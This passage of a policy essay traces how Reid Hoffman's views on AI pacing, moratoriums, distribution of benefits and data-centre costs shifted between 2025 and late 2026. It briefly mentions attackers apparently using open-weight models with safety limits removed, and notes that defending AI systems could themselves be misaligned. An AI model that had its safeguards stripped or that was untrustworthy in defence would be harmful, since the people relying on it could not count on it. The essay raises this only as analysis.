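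The essay is also more hopeful about coordination than *Superagency*, which argues that rivals find it harder to hold back as a technology becomes more powerful. In 2026, the technology's growing power led two of the industry's fiercest rivals to begin to agree on holding back, and Hoffman reasonably concludes that they can work together. He still calls the global cooperation needed for a moratorium unrealistic, although the last step of the plan he applauds also depends on cooperation with authoritarian governments. Amodei is more cautious than advocates of a moratorium, since he proposes that step only as far as it proves possible.

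Hoffman objects to a moratorium for essentially the same reason the book does. He argues that when well-intentioned people stop, others take over. Taken strictly, this argument also applies to slowing down, since any slowdown by careful companies gives careless ones some time to catch up. He must therefore think that more safety is worth a small loss of speed but not a complete stop. That is a sensible position, but it depends on how far behind the careless developers are and how much safety the extra time adds, so it cannot rule out every pause in advance.

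Hoffman has also kept the structure of the book's argument. *Superagency* held that prohibiting a bad future is not enough to get a good one. The essay applies the same reasoning to pacing, arguing that even a workable agreement on speed "leaves unanswered how the benefits will reach ordinary Americans". Hoffman does not argue that pacing would fail to make AI safer. He also still compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. In 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that countries which embraced a "cognitive industrial revolution" would gain as the early industrial countries had. In the essay, he writes that AI will again divide the world into societies that use the technology well and societies that live with other people's decisions.

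Hoffman's view has changed most on who should decide and what people should receive. In 2025 he told Fortune that the market could broadly choose. He now argues that if governments and companies can negotiate when AI is safe enough to advance, they can also negotiate how it will improve people's lives. He still sees a role for the market, but no longer relies on it to distribute the benefits.

In an interview with *The Washington Post*, he proposed that government and industry work together to give Americans free AI assistants for medical, educational and legal problems, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *美媒：领英联合创始人呼吁向怀疑者展示人工智能的好处* (2026). He wanted people to have such benefits from the start, rather than after a transition that might take a generation. The medical assistant is an old example of his, but in 2025 he mostly presented it as something companies could build and people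 would adopt. Such assistants would help people who cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer, but they would do less for workers who have lost their jobs, whom the essay puts at the centre of its case.

The tone towards the public has also changed. The book begins with people who were wrong to fear the telephone and the mainframe. In the essay, Hoffman mentions parents who have watched social media harm their children, and researchers who resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic over existential risk. If the people who build AI warn that it threatens jobs and lives, he writes, "they cannot then ask the public to welcome AI on faith". This is a better argument than the comparison with the telephone, because telephone companies did not warn the public that their product threatened lives.

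Hoffman seems to have reversed himself within five months on whether data centres raise electricity costs. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026) quotes him in April as saying that rising electricity costs had "no correlation" with data centres. In September he criticised accelerationists for denying the connection, and wrote that data centres had raised electricity costs by 20% in places such as New Jersey. Prices can rise for different reasons in different states, so a national figure might show no correlation while New Jersey residents pay more. But his April statement was much broader than a claim about national figures, and a family with a higher bill would have been right to distrust it.

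Hoffman is an investor in both companies whose leaders he praises. Common limits on speed could protect the public from these companies, but could also protect the companies from newer competitors. That is a reason to let people without shares in the leading companies help set the limits, not a reason to reject pacing. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which has its own stake in OpenAI, made a similar point in the industry responses Huamani collected. He welcomed deliberate pacing but said that a handful of entities could not be allowed to control it.

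### Hoffman in December

Hoffman's support for slower development had cooled, or at least become harder to interpret, by the end of the year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*, reports from a conference on 7 December, a week after Anthropic announced its delay, that Hoffman still did not want anyone to slow down. He said people often hope that slowing down will let them predict the future perfectly, and "you can't".

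Amodei asked for time to find and repair faults in existing systems before building stronger ones, not for time to predict the future. Hoffman is right that a delay does not make anyone better at prediction, but that reply is more effective against people who want to stop until they understand AI completely. It also leaves open whether he still approves of the kind of slowdown he praised in September.

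At the same event, Hoffman predicted a "cyber hurricane" in 2027 and pointed to attacks in October that heated supermarket refrigerators across France. He thought Iranian attackers had probably used open-weight models with the safety limits removed. France blames a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it. If Hoffman is right about the models, the attacks illustrate his old argument well, because a pause by Anthropic or OpenAI would not have removed anyone's access to those models.

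Hoffman's answer was to put more computing power and work into defence. This makes sense against human attackers, as Anthropic's programme for software companies showed. It is a weaker answer to a misaligned AI, because the defending systems must themselves be trustworthy, and developers would have to establish that before relying on them. When the interviewer asked about 2029, he said it would be "chaotic".
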